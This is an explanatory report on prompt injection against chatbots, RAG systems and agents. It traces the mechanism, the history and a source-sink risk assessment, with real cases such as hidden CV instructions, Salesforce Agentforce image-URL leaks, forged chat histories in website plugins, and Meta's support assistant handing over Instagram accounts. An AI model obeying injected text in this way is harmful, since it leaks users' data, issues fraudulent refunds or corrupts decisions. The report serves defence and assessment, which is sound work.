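# Prompt injection in chatbots, document tools, crawlers, retrieval systems and agents

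## What prompt injection is and why language models are open to it

Prompt injection is a security flaw in applications built on language models, in which the model acts on an outsider's text as if it were an instruction. Such an application gives the model its developer's instructions together with other text, some of which may come from an outsider. The outsider can exploit the flaw by writing something that the application will later read, without breaking into anything.

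In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruitment system that gives a model each candidate's CV with an instruction to score whether it meets the employer's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows that line, it has treated data as an instruction, and the candidate has made the recruiter's decision.

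A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it receives at one time, including instructions, messages, documents and the results of earlier actions. Developers put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which the application places in the context ahead of the user's messages. Untrusted text is any text in the context that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written or changed. A job candidate's CV is untrusted text even when the candidate is honest, because the term depends on who could have written it.

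A model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. An agent is a model that chooses tool calls and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. A browser agent does this on web pages, often in sessions where the user is already logged in. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application fetches passages from a document collection and adds them to the context for the model to use in answering a question. All of these bring more untrusted text into the context, and agents also increase the harm that a misled model can do.

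### How the pieces become one sequence

In the recruitment system, the path from CV to score runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer writes a system prompt that sets out the task and the employer's criteria.
2. The recruiter asks for a score. The application extracts the text of the CV, including any text that a human reader would not see on the page.
3. Software puts a label around each piece to mark its role: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the recruiter's request, "tool" for material fetched from outside, "assistant" for the model's own replies. It then joins everything into one string.
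4. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The same token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it.
5. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again, until the answer or the tool call is complete.

A chat window shows the user a conversation in separate turns, but the model receives one continuous stream that holds the system prompt, the messages, the tool results and the model's own earlier replies and reasoning (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*).

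The fourth step matters most for security. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) trace the calculation from that step in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. At each layer, the model updates its representation of a position in the text by taking a weighted sum over the positions it can draw on. When the model is about to give its verdict on the candidate, that sum contains terms from both the system prompt and the CV. These terms all have the same form, and their weights come from what the model learned in training. No rule in the calculation keeps the CV's terms out of the verdict, and the system could hardly assess CVs if one did.

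### Why labels do not enforce a boundary

Developers often add their own delimiters, such as tags or quotation marks around a document, with a note that the contents are only data. These delimiters are ordinary tokens, so an outsider can write the same ones inside the document. Role labels are harder to forge because providers insert them automatically, and when a user types something that looks like one, the software typically splits it into ordinary tokens that don't count as a label.

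Even a genuine label only influences the model. Training makes the model more likely to follow text labelled "system" than text labelled "user", and more likely to treat "tool" text as information rather than as instructions. An operating system protects a file by checking which account made the request and refusing any account without permission, however persuasive the request. A language model has no such check. Its output depends on both the label and the wording of the text, so the wording can outweigh the label.

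Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh role labels in a model's internal representation of text. They took neutral passages from web pages, wrapped each one in five different role labels, and trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to identify the label. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct labels in place, the probe rated the model's reasoning passages 85 percent likely to be reasoning. With every label removed, it rated them 83 percent likely. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in "user" labels, the reasoning passages still scored 85 percent as reasoning and only 2 percent as user text.

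The measure also tracks how often attacks succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the model's confusion about roles was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest. This evidence is limited, because a probe needs access to a model's internals and outside researchers cannot run it on closed commercial models. The model tested, gpt-oss-20b, also separates its roles unusually cleanly, which makes it a convenient case. Still, the finding fits a doubt that Wang, Jiang and colleagues had already raised in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) about whether training against injection teaches models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers.

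### Direct and indirect injection, 2022 to 2023

In a direct prompt injection, the person using the application types or pastes in the attack. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in content that the application later reads for someone else. The job applicant's hidden line is an indirect injection because the applicant never uses the recruiter's system.

Direct injection came to light first. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public on 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported it. Between the private report and its publication, Riley Goodside found the same weakness and posted examples on Twitter. Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model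 at the time, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a competing instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instead. It did so again after Goodside warned it that the passage might contain tricks.

The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained why the problem mattered. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining a fixed instruction to whatever a user typed, so any user could add instructions that competed with the developer's. Willison later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term four months earlier. Within days of Willison's post, Twitter users publicly demonstrated the attack on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. They got it to reveal its system prompt, threaten the US president and accuse a senator of being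 a serial killer. The damage was to the startup's reputation and the secrecy of its prompt.

In these cases the attacker was the application's own user, and the harm fell mostly on its developer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could also be a third party. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser, and steered it with instructions on the page that the user could not see. In one test the chatbot tried to get the user's real name and then offered a link that would have passed it on. In others it gave false summaries of search results. The researchers placed the instructions in pages on their own computers, so no real user was exposed.

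Greshake and colleagues also built test applications on GPT-4 with mock versions of email, an address book and a memory. A message in the mock inbox caused the model to forward that message to the user's contacts, and an instruction saved to memory took effect again in a later session. The attack was much weaker on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, where success depended heavily on the surrounding files and dropped in larger projects. These demonstrations, some of them against mock tools, are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use, but they showed that one was possible in Bing Chat, which was already open to the public. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but let similar text through when it arrived in a web page.

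Some attacks have features of both direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website secretly adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT. This is direct by the definition above because the instruction arrives in the user's own message, but the user is the victim. It therefore helps to ask who wrote the text, as well as who delivered it, when assessing a system.

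### Jailbreaks and poisoned training data

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its maker's safety rules. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Under Willison's definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection occurs only when someone has combined trusted and untrusted strings. Someone who coaxes a bare chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, even if no developer's instruction was involved.

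A good score on jailbreak tests is weak evidence of safety against prompt injection. A model that refuses every harmful request could still approve a CV or forward an email on a stranger's instructions, because neither action breaks a safety rule. An attack can also combine jailbreaking and prompt injection, when the injected text contains a jailbreak. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of AI threats, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A buyer who reads "prompt injection protection" on a product page therefore has to find out which problem the vendor means.

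In training-data poisoning, the attacker alters the material a model learns from, which changes the model for everyone who uses it. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and works through the context while the application is running. Greshake and colleagues conclude that prompt injection takes less technical skill than backdoor attacks on models and almost no control over the model. Confusingly, people also use "poisoning" for planting documents in a RAG collection. If those documents reach the model only when the application fetches them, the attack is indirect prompt injection.

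### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, a well-known web security flaw. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A careless website builds a query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed, such as a username to look up. If the visitor types characters that end the username and begin a new command, the database runs that command too. Attackers have used this to read or alter entire databases.

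Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the query with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The database works out the query's structure from the developer's text alone, then fills in the value. If a visitor types a complete SQL command, the database merely searches for a user with that name. This defence does not depend on recognising an attack, so new wording cannot defeat it.

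In 2022, Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models already accepted the two separately, and that injection through the data input still worked. By April 2023, Willison considered the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. Separating the inputs helps little if the model still processes their contents in the same way.

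David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, cross-site scripting (in which a web page runs an attacker's script) and buffer overflows (in which input overruns its place in memory). In all of them, a system mistakes data for instructions. In the other three, however, the machine processes data and instructions differently, and the successful fixes enforce that difference. Inside a language model, David C writes, there is only ever the "next token". Training a model to favour instructions, marking passages as data and scanning for attacks all try to impose a distinction that the model itself does not make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one parameterised queries provided for SQL injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026)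 makes the same point about grammar. A parser can tell a command from a value in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar. Natural language has no grammar that would allow this, so "approve this application" can be an order, a quotation or part of a candidate's work history.

For this reason David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Security staff who accept it will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, and may believe a vendor who claims to sell one. The post recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In the recruitment system, the model can put candidates forward, and a candidate, who has no such power, gets the model to use it for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose authority is behind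 each request. A language model cannot make that check reliably, because it infers authority from the same text that the attacker helped to write.

The designer should therefore assume the model will sometimes be misled, and limit the consequences with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in August that the NCSC had since urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents. Agents have the most authority for an attacker to misuse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

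### How low the failure rate can go

David C shows that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, but not how often attackers will manage to exploit this. The claim that a model makes no distinction between the two is slightly too strong if taken literally. Ye and colleagues could train their probes only because role labels leave a trace inside the model. Models learn a tendency to distinguish instructions from data, but other cues can override it.

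Pant and colleagues state the limit mathematically. Suppose a detector must use one of the model's internal representations to decide whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate any detector can reach is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the distributions of the two kinds of representation are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so perfect detection requires no overlap. Raw embeddings are certain to overlap, since instructions and documents share common words. For the richer representations deeper in the model, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. Even if they are right, the error rate could still be low. A TV of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1 percent and a TV of 0.9998 gives 0.01 percent, and the theorem does not establish which of these a well-trained model could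 reach.

The result also covers only models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way and make their own control decisions. It does not apply where separate software decides whether a tool call may go ahead, or where the architecture keeps the two kinds of text apart. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt at architectural separation that rotates the embeddings of data tokens, giving the model a signal from the first layer onward of which tokens are instructions. Models modified this way separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. Unlike a parameterised query, however, the method does not guarantee that data will never be treated as instructions.

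Measured failure rates vary widely. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, which hid a standard injection in a web page, most models failed at most 2 percent of the time, but gpt-oss-20b failed 26 percent. Their write-up also cites two other tests. In one from May 2026, automated attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 11 percent of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 25 percent. In an earlier one, skilled people who could revise their attacks succeeded against the leading models of late 2025 nearly every time. Newer models have replaced all of these, and it is still disputed whether further training can make the failure rate negligible.

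Even a low success rate for attacks may be too high. *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) argues that a defence against SQL injection that worked in 99 percent of cases would eventually fail, because attackers keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A job applicant may get only one attempt, but someone who can email a company's assistant can try again every day.

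## Tracing untrusted text from where it enters to what it can cause

Since some attacks will get past the model, an assessor needs to know what a successful one could do. This requires listing the system's entry points, which are the places where untrusted text can get into the context, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. It also requires listing the system's effects, meaning anything the model's output can cause, from a sentence on a screen to a payment.

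OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes this approach from source-sink analysis, a method for following data through a program. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that can do damage. Lecture slides from UT Austin list emails, web pages and stale files as typical sources, and command shells, networks and cloud services as typical sinks.

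### The procedure

1. List everything that enters the context. The best evidence is a log of the full text that the application sends to the model, because a design document can easily omit file names, saved memories or messages from other agents. Descriptions of tools belong on the list too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.
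2. Note who could have written or changed each item. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts the possible writers into developers, operators, users, other agents, suppliers of components, and the environment, which covers everyone else. One item can have several writers. An order record may hold fields from staff next to a field that a customer typed, and the assessor should go by the least trusted of them.
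3. List every effect of the output. Some effects look like mere display. If the application loads an image from an address that the model wrote, the request for the image can carry private data to whoever owns that address. A link does the same when the user clicks it. A saved note is also an effect, and so is a score that someone relies on.
4. Check each pairing of entry point and effect. Can text from this entry point be in the context when the model produces this effect? Cross out a pairing only if ordinary software makes it impossible. An instruction in the system prompt is not enough. Check combinations of capabilities as well: OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that access to sensitive data and the power to send messages outside together create a path for disclosure.
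5. Rate each remaining pairing by its worst result. David C puts the impact of an injection at whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools. OpenAI's enterprise guide adds a stopping point, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious outcome an agent can reach before another independent decision. If the payment software refuses refunds above £20, the assessor rates a £20 refund, multiplied by the number of times an attacker could repeat it.

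Irreversible results deserve a higher rating, as do those that would be hard to detect afterwards.

This method is pessimistic because it ignores how likely an attack is to succeed. But success rates, which a later section compares by type of system, vary with the model and the attacker's persistence, whereas the list of effects changes only when the system does. Likelihood is more useful afterwards, for deciding which of several equally serious pairings to fix first. The list needs updating when the system changes, because an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write.

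### Two rules of thumb

Someone connecting a few tools to a personal assistant is unlikely to take the time to draw up a full table. Two published rules offer a quicker check.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can make it fetch the data and send it out. GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, supplied all three capabilities by itself. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

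In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers outside communication generally the easiest of the three parts of the lethal trifecta to remove, and he praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for restricting it directly. This ChatGPT setting, which OpenAI was rolling out in June 2026, uses ordinary software to limit network requests that could carry data to an attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

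- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. "Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or placing an order, which can do harm without leaking anything. The name comes partly from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, Chromium's programmers have had a rule since 2019 to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

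Meta applies its rule to an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message could make the assistant forward private mail to the attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict C, the developer can let the assistant send only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

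In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled any two properties together as "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. That pair can do harm without private data. The agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated society, had no private data, yet they read one another's messages and had tools for committing crimes in their world. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can act only where nothing important is at stake. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but the assessor must then recognise every system that matters, and doing so takes up most of the longer procedure.

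Supervision is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a request blindly. In an Anthropic study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session in which the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic published the result in support of an automated alternative, so it had an interest in the outcome, but even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, most people would have approved the command.

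### Corrupted decisions

The CV screener from the previous section can pass both rules. Suppose it reads one CV at a time, has no network access and shows the recruiter a score. It cannot leak anything or change any records, but a hidden line in a CV can still get the wrong candidate an interview. If the employer connects the score to software that books interviews automatically, the Rule of Two requires supervision, because the screener now changes something in a sensitive system. Yet a recruiter who trusts the score would book much the same interviews by hand.

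Preventing data from leaving a system doesn't stop injected text from influencing its answers or the decisions based on them. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page for Lockdown Mode, which Willison quotes, that an injection in a cached web page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" that its rule does not cover. That label fits a poor restaurant recommendation, but misinformation that affects a hiring decision can have more serious consequences.

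Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call this problem judgment manipulation and define what it would take to prevent it. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent must read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be added text that should make no difference to the correct answer, such as the hidden line in a CV. The agent has "judgment integrity" if, for every such δ,

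J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means that someone has inserted δ into the material. An employer can test for particular failures by scoring the same CV with and without a hidden line. Establishing the property for every possible insertion is much harder, partly because people may disagree about whether a boast is relevant to the job.

The definition also covers persuasion that contains no instruction, such as a research paper that describes itself as the best in its field and leads an AI reviewer to rate it too highly. This is not prompt injection in the strict sense, but it enters by the same route and distorts the same decision, and controls on tool calls do not prevent it. CaMeL, for example, is a design that works out the agent's actions from the user's request alone. Qu and colleagues give it full marks for keeping outsiders' text from choosing those actions but none for protecting the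 agent's judgment, because a biased review requires no unauthorised action.

### A shop's support assistant

In this example, a clothes shop's support assistant answers signed-in customers by chat. In every conversation, the application puts the customer's name, address and order history into the context. The assistant also reads four kinds of untrusted text: the customer's messages, order notes (which the buyer types at checkout and the courier can add to), product reviews, and a supplier's web page with sizes and materials.

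The chatbot acts without human approval. It writes replies, which can include clickable links to any address. It can refund the current customer's orders to the card that paid for them. It can also save a note, such as a remark that a jacket runs small, to a shared file that it reads at the start of every later conversation.

Four entry points and four effects make 16 pairings, and the assessor cannot rule out any of them because all the text shares one context. In the table, "medium" means false or embarrassing words, and "high" means lost money or exposed private data. "Severe" means that an instruction can keep working in conversations that never contain the original text.

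| Entry point and who can write it | Reply text | Clickable link | Refund | Saved note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages: the customer, or the author of anything the customer pastes | Medium: an embarrassing reply or a false promise | High: pasted text sends the customer's details to its author | High: the customer gets the money back and keeps the goods | Severe: one customer steers the assistant's conversations with others |
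| Order notes: the buyer or the courier | Medium: false news about a delivery | High: a courier obtains the buyer's order history | High: the buyer gets the money back and keeps the goods | Severe: a remark on one order affects every customer |
| Product reviews: anyone with an account | Medium: false advice to people who ask about the product | High: a stranger collects the details of people who click | High: the shop refunds customers who never asked | Severe: the instruction survives the review's removal |
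| Supplier's web page: the supplier, or anyone who can alter the page | Medium: false claims about a rival's goods | High: the supplier or an intruder collects customers' details | High: the shop loses money on a rival's sales | Severe: the instruction survives a correction to the page |

The link in the first row rates high because a customer may paste text that a website has secretly altered, as in the exploit Greshake and colleagues described. The link might look harmless if customers were the only attackers, since they could send out only their own details.

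Order notes are easy to overlook because a delivery instruction does not look like a message to the assistant. A similar field caused a leak in Salesforce's Agentforce, which Willison covered in September 2025. Researchers at Noma Security entered text in a web form that feeds sales enquiries into Salesforce. When a Salesforce user asked the assistant about the enquiry, it put sales contacts' email addresses into an image URL. The image request sent them to an expired domain that Salesforce's settings still listed as trusted. The researchers had registered the domain, so the data in their demonstration went to their own server. Salesforce corrected the settings and stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

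The ratings within each column are the same because, once all the text shares a context, how bad the result can be depends on the effect. The entry point determines who can cause that result and how easily. If the shop stopped the assistant from reading reviews, fewer people could attack it, but the remaining attackers could still trigger a refund.

All four pairings with the saved note are severe, and the one that starts from a customer's message is the most urgent. Any customer can attempt it in private, see how the assistant responds and try again, whereas a review is public. If the attempt succeeds, the note enters the next customer's conversation, where it can trigger a refund or produce a link. This makes the file of notes a fifth entry point, open to everyone in the first column. In Chu's terms, the attack is cross-session, with what appears to be an ordinary write to memory in the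 first conversation and an ordinary read in the second. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which runs to April 2026, tests for such attacks.

Both rules of thumb flag the shop's assistant, but both are incomplete. Removing the link would break the trifecta but do nothing about the refunds. The Rule of Two calls for supervision but doesn't identify which pairings need it most. It also applies session by session, so it could miss the notes file. A session in which staff showed the assistant no customer text would seem to have no untrusted input, even though the notes file had already brought some in.

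A real assessment of this assistant would also include the systems around it. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Browser agents and other systems

The shop's assistant is not a browser agent, because it reads one web page but does not operate any. The same questions apply to every common type of system.

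| System | Who can write the text | Is a user watching? | What can act on the output | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes or opens | Usually, but the user may not see hidden text | The user, by believing a reply or clicking a link | The conversation, and any saved memory |
| Document tool | Whoever wrote the CV, paper, email or advert | Often only when the result appears | A person or program that relies on the summary or score | The recorded result |
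| Crawler | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page | No | The search index or dataset that takes in its output | Cached pages and the data taken from them |
| RAG system | Anyone who can add to or edit the collection | The user sees the answer, but perhaps not the passages behind it | The user, and any link or image the application displays | The planted document, until someone removes it |
| Tool-using agent | Senders of emails, authors of files and issues, makers of tools | Sometimes, often only at approval requests | Email, code, files and payments | Changes to those systems, and saved memory |
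| Browser agent | Site owners, and anyone who can post or advertise on a page | Sometimes, perhaps from another tab | Clicks and forms, including those in logged-in accounts | Changes to those accounts, and saved memory |

Every row lists an outsider who can supply text and what that text could cause. Only the last row involves an agent operating web pages. Crawlers and many document tools also run without a user present to notice something odd, whereas a browser agent may have one.

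In June 2025, Willison listed 17 products from which researchers had shown that injected text could extract data, including Slack, Google NotebookLM, Writer.com and GitLab's coding assistant. Only one, OpenAI's Operator, was a browser agent, so the flaw does not require a browser. Vendors fixed almost all the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. We can't tell from the list which type of system is most dangerous, because its contents depend on where researchers looked and browser agents were still new.

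There is still a good case for treating browser agents with special care. The assessor of the shop's assistant could list four entry points and four effects, but nobody can list all of a browser agent's in advance. Its entry points include every page it might open, including any comments and adverts, and its effects include almost anything the user could do in any logged-in account. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but an agent that reads a forum in one tab and the user's email in another can carry text between them.

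OpenAI's advice reflects this risk. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-out mode for tasks that do not need the user's accounts. In that mode, the agent cannot access the user's credentials. Stuckey considered logged-in mode most suitable for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. OpenAI also tells users to check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

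Willison approved of logged-out mode but thought it unfair to leave such security decisions to users. Atlas also had a "watch mode" that was supposed to pause the agent when the user left a sensitive page. Around the launch, Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, but the agent carried on.

A browser agent is especially dangerous when it opens arbitrary pages while logged in to the user's accounts, but it can also run without those logins. Meta gives the example of a web research assistant that runs in an isolated browser with no saved logins. Meta's hypothetical email assistant could do its user more harm, even without a browser, because it reads messages from strangers, has access to private mail and can send replies.

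## Chatbots and customer-service assistants

Suppose the clothes shop stopped its assistant from refunding orders, producing links, saving notes, and reading order notes, reviews or the supplier's page. The assistant would then receive only a system prompt and one customer's messages, and return plain text to that customer. Unless the customer pastes in somebody else's words, only direct injection is possible, and the attacker is the only person who reads the result.

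### A chatbot with no tools

A customer might try to extract the chatbot's system prompt. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) tried this on 300 randomly chosen websites that used the same chatbot plugin, and obtained the prompt from 219. Most were not worth stealing, since 76 percent were minor, non-sensitive variations on standard templates. Disclosure matters when a prompt contains private data, or when an instruction in it is the only thing preventing some action. In both cases, the developer's mistake was to rely on the prompt staying secret or being obeyed.

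A chatbot that doesn't reveal its system prompt may still disclose the rest of its context. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, tested a company's support assistant that refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt. It did reveal its tool calls, the documents it had retrieved and the output of its safety classifier. El Yadini considers filtering the output the only reliable fix. An operator who keeps confidential documents out of the context doesn't have to depend on the filter to protect them.

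The customer might also get the chatbot to insult a rival or promise a jacket for a penny. This deceives nobody, because the customer reading the promise engineered it. A screenshot can still embarrass the shop, and if the bot replies in public, as the recruitment startup's Twitter bot did, other people can see the reply without one. The same false promise would be far more serious if the chatbot made it to a customer who had asked an honest question.

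Finally, a visitor can use the commercial model behind a sales chatbot for unrelated work, such as writing computer code, while the website's owner pays for each answer. Of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues obtained, 97 percent included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's purpose. Limits on messages and spending restrict the owner's loss even when the chatbot doesn't follow that instruction.

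### The chatbot-plugin study

Small businesses often install a plugin that connects their website to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 of these plugins, seven for WordPress and ten for any website, by installing each one on a test site and inspecting its network traffic. They then searched the August 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found the plugins on 10,417 websites. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474.

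Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the original sites, failed to protect the conversation history. A model retains nothing between calls, so the application must resend the earlier conversation with each new message. These eight plugins left this to the visitor's browser and did not check what it sent. A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies and, with seven of the eight, add messages labelled "system", although role labels are usually harder to forge.

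On the 300 live sites, a plain request for the system prompt worked 1 percent of the time, while forged messages worked 55 or 56 percent of the time, depending on the label. The forged messages also contained attack text, so the researchers tested the effect of the label separately in a laboratory. They built a sales chatbot for a water bottle brand and tried to make it write code, with ten runs on each of five OpenAI models. The attack never worked as a user message. As a forged system message, it worked in 49 of the 50 runs when the developer's prompt set no firm limits, in 31 when the prompt forbade unrelated tasks, and in 12 when it specifically forbade coding. The label made less difference on some other models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the code in all ten runs from an ordinary user message when the prompt set no firm limits.

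Stricter prompts did not prevent attacks on the chatbot's tools. The researchers also connected their chatbot to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and tried to make it post a malicious link in a company-wide channel. On the OpenAI models, forged system messages succeeded in 15 of 50 runs with the loosest prompt and 30 of 50 with the strictest. Two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, account for the rise, so this is weak evidence that strict prompts do harm. Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the exact rates are out of date.

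The figure of 8,000 sites also overstates the number of working chatbots. Only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers visited from their full list had a chatbot that answered. Ordinary web engineering can fix the vulnerability. The server can keep the conversation history itself or sign each message to detect changes. Kaya and colleagues reported the problem to the plugins' makers in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin, used on about 4,000 sites, had moved the history to its own servers. The second most popular, used on about 2,400, remained vulnerable. It only logs a warning, because some of its workflows rely on changing messages.

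### Features that expose other people

A visitor who forges a chat history still mostly interferes with their own conversation. Attacks harm other people through the features that operators add to the chatbot.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy text from the operator's website into the chatbot's context without separating the operator's words from anyone else's. To see how often this happened in practice, Kaya and colleagues took 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and asked their chatbots about existing customer reviews, without planting any themselves. Of the 36 shops that displayed reviews, 13 had chatbots that gave details from them. The true number may be higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

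Seven plugins inserted the copied text under the "system" label, so a stranger's review had the same label as the developer's instructions. In the laboratory, a planted product comment contained instructions for the water-bottle chatbot to search for a rival brand and show the results to a customer. Across 11 models, with the loosest prompt, the attack succeeded in 13 percent of runs when the comment carried the "tool" label and about 40 percent when the software appended it to the system prompt. The makers of the two most popular plugins had done nothing about this vulnerability when the study appeared.

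Records can also contain text written by outsiders. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a controlled test on bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They transferred €0.02 to an account and put an injection in the payment's description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, it displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message is more convincing than a stranger's email because it appears in the bank's own app and can mention real payments. The bank's existing filters missed the injection because the description looked harmless on its own, but bunq's later fixes stopped the attack. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents and so benefits from the conclusion that filters are not enough.

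An injected link in a chatbot's reply can lead the customer to a fake login page, and an injected image can leak the customer's data without a click. Uploaded files carry the same danger when someone other than the uploader wrote them.

**Looking up and changing customer records.** Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an attack on a travel-booking agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code tool for building agents. The researchers booked a trip for $0. They also obtained other customers' credit card details by asking for several reservation numbers at once, which Tenable stresses took no trickery.

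Attackers found a similar gap at Meta in May 2026. They asked its AI support assistant to attach a new email address to someone else's Instagram account, then reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the defaced accounts included the Obama White House's. According to Roth's *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts* (2026), Meta told the state of Maine that hackers had probably taken over 20,225 accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that takeovers continued for a day after Meta declared the problem fixed.

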